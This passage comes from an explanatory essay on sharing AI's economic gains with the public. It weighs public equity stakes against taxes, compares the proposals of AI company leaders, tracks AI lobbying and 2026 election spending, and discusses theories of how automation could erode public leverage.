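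The fund would also be risky because it would hold shares in a single industry. Eight technology companies with AI businesses already make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service, so many Americans' pensions already depend on them. If AI investment collapsed and caused a recession, the fund would shrink just as tax revenue fell and people lost their jobs. The fund could reduce this risk by selling some AI shares and buying shares in other industries, but then it would gain less if AI succeeded.

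A higher corporate tax could raise similar sums without making the government a shareholder. Suppose a company makes $100 of taxable profit, pays the 21% federal tax and distributes the remaining $79. A 5% stake would bring the government another $3.95, for the same total as a tax rate of about 25%. A 50% stake would bring another $39.50, equivalent to a rate of 60.5%. The corporate tax already gives the government a financial interest in the AI companies it regulates, so the conflict of interest from owning shares would not be entirely new.

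A tax brings in cash when a company makes a taxable profit but pays no dividend, and it can apply to companies that use AI to replace workers as well as those that develop it. Shares are better when profits are far off or hard to tax, because they still have a market value and the government can sell them. Companies can also donate shares without waiting for Congress, which is likely to appeal most to those that expect to be taxed otherwise.

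### How Alaska and Norway differ

Supporters of public stakes in AI often point to the funds that Alaska and Norway built from oil. The summary of Sanders's bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the Alaska Permanent Fund at more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident. Zuckerman puts Norway's fund at more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. Sanders's fund would begin with about $20,500 per US resident, and a fund with 5% stakes in the same companies would have about $2,050 per resident.

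Alaska and Norway owned their oil, so they could charge companies for extracting it, and Norway also earned money from its state-owned energy companies, as The Fulcrum notes. AI companies, however, belong to private investors. Sanders argues that AI is also a public resource because developers trained it on books, songs, code and conversations from millions of people. That may be a good reason to make developers pay for what they used, but it does not show that the public's contribution was worth exactly half of each company. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional, a problem that a donation would avoid.

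The oil funds also received cash, which they invested elsewhere. Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, so it depends less and less on oil. It now provides more money for the national budget than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. A fund that received AI shares and kept them would still depend on the AI industry.

Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund, but legislators decide how to split the fund's money between dividends and public services. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payments took less than 1% of the fund's value. Sanders gets his figure of $1,023 by assuming that the whole 5% goes to direct payments, although his bill would also let Congress spend it on health care, education and housing.

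Congress could also sell the shares. Policy Soup's *Require that Federal Government equity stakes in private companies be liquidated* (2026) describes a Republican bill, introduced two days before Sanders's, that would require the government to sell its stakes in private companies and use the money to pay down the national debt. If a later Congress did this with a $7 trillion AI fund, taxpayers would owe less, but the yearly payments would end.

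## Taxes, political spending and the public's leverage

A developer that would not give up profits on its own might accept a tax that its rivals also had to pay, because they could not then free-ride on its contribution. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that governments may need to tax AI companies or their investors more heavily. But the industry's traceable election spending has gone into a fight over regulation, and outsiders cannot tell how much the companies spend to influence tax policy.

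### What the companies have said

The oldest and most detailed proposal is Altman's (2021) essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which called for a yearly tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and another of 2.5% on the value of private land. An American Equity Fund would divide the proceeds among all adult citizens. Altman assumed that American companies, then worth $50 trillion, and land worth $30 trillion would double in value within a decade and lose 15% because of the tax. Taxing the remaining $136 trillion at 2.5% would give each of 250 million adults about $13,600 a year (Altman says $13,500). He preferred a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad.

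If OpenAI paid this tax by issuing new shares, the public would receive 4.8% of the company over two years and 22% over ten. The one-off 5% stake that Altman reportedly floated in 2026 is therefore worth about two years of the tax he proposed in 2021. At a 2022 seminar, recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman called his own economic and policy predictions "probably bad".

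OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper is vaguer. In its main sentence on tax, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI suggests higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and "exploring" taxes related to automated labour. It also warns that AI could reduce the payroll tax revenue that funds programmes such as Social Security. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) contrasts these ideas with recent American policy, which cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. According to Goldman (2026), critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

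In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models process, and developers usually charge by the token.) Anthropic would pay the tax, and he said it was plainly not in his economic interest. In his January 2026 essay, he told billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He was urging them to pre-empt a worse tax, though he also made a moral case.

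Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more conditional. It first recommends better data on job losses, then wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. Amodei expects long-term income support to be necessary only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and he says that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. He does not define the companies or give a rate. The headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, makes the proposal sound much firmer than it is.

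The other large developers have no well-known position on a special tax on AI. Google called for new international tax rules in a June 2019 blog post, and Mark Zuckerberg accepted in February 2020 that such rules might make Facebook, now Meta, pay more tax. In January 2026 Microsoft promised not to ask towns for lower property taxes on its data centres. Elon Musk has predicted a "universal high income" without explaining who would pay for it, and in October 2021 he attacked a Senate plan to tax billionaires on shares they had not sold.

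| Company | Profits | Tokens, compute or automated work | Capital or property | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open to higher taxes | Open to exploring them | Open to higher capital gains tax; Altman proposed 2.5% a year on company value | Altman's essay, March 2021; company paper, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Open to taxing "relevant companies" | Amodei suggested about 3% of revenue | Open to higher capital gains tax | Amodei's interview, May 2025, and essay, June 2026 |
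| Google | Supported new international rules | No known position | No known position | Blog post, June 2019 |
| Meta | Accepted that new rules might cost it more | No known position | No known position | Zuckerberg's speech, February 2020 |
| Microsoft | No known position on a new AI tax | No known position | Will not seek lower local property taxes for data centres | Company pledge, January 2026 |
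| Musk's companies | No known position on a new AI tax | No known position | Musk opposed taxing billionaires' unsold shares | Musk's post, October 2021 |

### Which taxes would cost them money

A company that makes a loss can support a higher profit tax at no immediate cost. Raising the corporate rate by three percentage points would cost OpenAI, which makes a loss, nothing for now, but would cost Alphabet up to $4.8 billion a year at its 2025 profit. Profitable developers can also postpone much of their tax. A law Congress passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately, so a developer that buys $10 billion of servers can lower that year's tax by as much as $2.1 billion, though its later deductions will be smaller. A profit tax may therefore raise the least revenue in the years when companies are building fastest.

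A token tax would apply straight away. At the revenue they earned in the third quarter of 2026, a 3% tax would cost Anthropic about $2 billion a year and OpenAI $1.2 billion, though they could pass some of this on to customers. The total could pay 81,000 people $40,000 each. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that taxing tokens or compute would penalise people for adopting a new technology, and notes that investors may owe tax anyway when they sell AI shares. At the 2022 seminar, the tax economist William Gale made a similar complaint about taxing robots, saying he did not know what counted as a robot, since a washing machine also saves labour. He liked the spirit of Altman's plan, but worried about how officials would administer it and how many people would shift wealth to avoid it.

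A company that sincerely wants such a tax can be expected to spend money and political effort to get one passed. No AI developer is publicly known to have funded a campaign for a higher tax on itself.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

The companies' lobbying spending is growing quickly from a low base. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the next quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that these two and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

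Companies have to disclose which subjects they lobbied on, and taxation is one of the official categories. But they do not have to report how much they spent on each subject, so these totals could include a great deal of spending on tax lobbying or almost none.

Election spending is easier to interpret. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). These groups had spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats by early November, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

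Two rival networks spent the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a linked nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

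Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The groups then became more cautious, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

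Both networks campaigned over regulation, and neither is known for a position on taxing AI. This may reflect what Congress and the states were debating, because no AI tax was close to passing. If one were, the companies could easily afford to fight it, since a 3% token tax would cost OpenAI and Anthropic $79 million in nine days. Regulation and taxation also overlap. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft are pushing for a federal law to override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law might also stop a state from taxing tokens or compute.

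### California's billionaire tax

The clearest opposition to a tax has come from founders and investors, over a measure that was not specifically about AI. The proposal would impose a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026 (Dunshee, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom worked against it, according to Fortune (2026). Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defence company Anduril, said it would force founders to sell large parts of their companies. Google co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly gave $20 million in January to a group that opposed the tax, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was perfectly fine with it.

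These were personal positions, and no frontier AI developer took a well-known position as a company. If all seven of Anthropic's founders were liable, a 5% tax on the shares they held in October would come to about $7 billion at the offer price. That is a sixteenth of what they have pledged to give away, but the state could force them to pay the tax.

### How automation could weaken the pressure to share

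Several writers think the public will have less power to demand a share of the gains as AI improves. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the future economy to a country that lives on oil. Governments and companies now invest in people's education and health partly because they need productive workers. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to do so, and many such governments have neglected or repressed their citizens. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give powerful people income that, like oil revenue, does not depend on other people's work.

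*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone becomes greedier or makes a decision that looks like an attack on the public. People deliberately influence the economy and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because both depend on human workers, officials and soldiers. If a company keeps its staff while rivals replace theirs with cheaper AI, it loses customers, and the companies that survive are those that need people least. Their owners can then use their wealth to influence the law, which may speed up the replacement of workers.

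Strikes are the first kind of pressure to weaken. Unions won money in the mines and on the docks because they could stop production, but an insurer that uses AI to handle claims loses little if its few remaining clerks walk out.

The tax base may shrink too. In the earlier example, an insurer replaced $10 million of clerks' wages with a $3 million AI service. If it had employed 250 single clerks at $40,000 each, the federal government would have collected roughly $2.2 million a year in payroll and income taxes. The insurer's extra profit, including the payroll tax it no longer pays, would bring in about $1.6 million at the 21% corporate rate. An AI developer without profits would owe no corporate income tax. The government would have $0.6 million less to spend just as the clerks needed help, and a 3% token tax would make up only $90,000 of the loss. If competition made the insurer pass its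 savings on to policyholders, the loss would be larger, at least until policyholders spent the savings on something else the government taxes.

A government in this position could raise taxes on AI companies, but it would then depend on a few very large taxpayers, who could threaten to build elsewhere. Companies would also risk less by breaking their promises. The fear of slack work and disputes helped hold employers to their promises in the 1920s. If AI does the work, that fear disappears, and a company could more easily delay its charitable payments for another year.

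*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. Elites could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor knew that the payments might stop once the threat of revolt had passed, whereas the vote gave them lasting power over taxes.

A simplified version of their model shows when a promise is enough. Let *T* be what the elite pays the poor in a year when revolt threatens, *q* the chance of a similar threat in each later year, and δ the value today of a dollar next year. The elite pays only when it feels threatened, so its promise is worth

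*T* + δ*qT*/(1 − δ).

If *T* is $10 billion, δ is 0.9 and a revolt would be worth $60 billion to the poor, then with a *q* of 0.6 the promise is worth $64 billion and the poor accept it. With a *q* of 0.1, it is worth only $19 billion, so the elite has to offer something more durable, such as the vote. With the vote, the poor could collect $10 billion every year, which is worth $100 billion. A constant threat of revolt can therefore be less likely to win the poor the vote than an occasional one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance without giving up elite control.

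Automation could lower *q* by reducing the public's power over the companies every year. If so, a promise to share later is worth least to people who expect to lose their leverage, and they should insist now on something that will last after that leverage is gone, such as shares held by an independent party or a tax already in law. If AI could also replace police and soldiers, even a revolt might achieve little, and the elite would no longer need to offer anything.

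### Voters, customers and staff

Most of these theories' predictions are untested, and Americans already have the vote, which doesn't depend on having a job. Retired people can't threaten to strike, but the federal government spends about $2.5 trillion a year on Social Security and Medicare, most of it for them. They vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that people who don't work lose their share. The comparison is imperfect because retired people paid into these programmes while they worked, and today's workers pay much of the cost and expect the same treatment later. Most voters think a 25-year-old who never finds a job has a weaker claim.

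Customers also keep some power, since companies need somebody to buy what they make. But people who lose their wages can buy less, and a developer that sells mainly to businesses can keep growing while those people cut back. AI developers' own staff are in a stronger position because they can leave for a rival, and many own shares that they have pledged to charity. Their position may also weaken as AI does more of their work. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies.

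Not all oil-rich countries fit the idea of a "resource curse". Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its voters made sure the money went into a public fund. Kuwait is not a full democracy, yet it provides its citizens with free health care and many government jobs. Roughly two-thirds of its residents are foreigners, who get much less. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Even the optimistic cases offer little comfort to displaced workers abroad, who cannot vote in the country where an AI developer pays its taxes.

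### Public hostility in 2026

The public's leverage over AI companies seems to have grown in 2026, even as AI took over more work. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. On election day in November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Sledge says the super PACs retreated from close races because of this hostility and fears about jobs.

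However, few people vote mainly on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Taxing companies is popular in general, and 63% of Americans wanted higher taxes on large businesses in a Pew survey published in March 2025. That survey did not ask about AI, and public support for taxing business has not stopped Congress from cutting companies' taxes.

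Data centres give local people a form of leverage that does not depend on their jobs, because developers need land, electricity and permits. Local people have already won concessions. Amodei says that AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, and that Anthropic has pledged to do so. Microsoft's promise on property taxes is a response to the same pressure. But these payments help people who live near data centres or share a power grid with them, so a clerk who loses her job 1,000 miles away gets nothing. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may also build it in another town.

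Amodei sees the hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxieties, which he wants politicians to address directly. His own plan would delay income support until job losses proved large and lasting. Waiting avoids an unnecessary tax if AI creates enough new jobs. But if Drago and Laine are right, workers would have to win that tax after losing much of their power. Altman's 2021 plan avoids this problem because Congress would pass the tax at the start, and the rate would reach 2.5% once the economy had grown by half. A later Congress could repeal it, but by then every adult would be receiving the money and have a reason to object.
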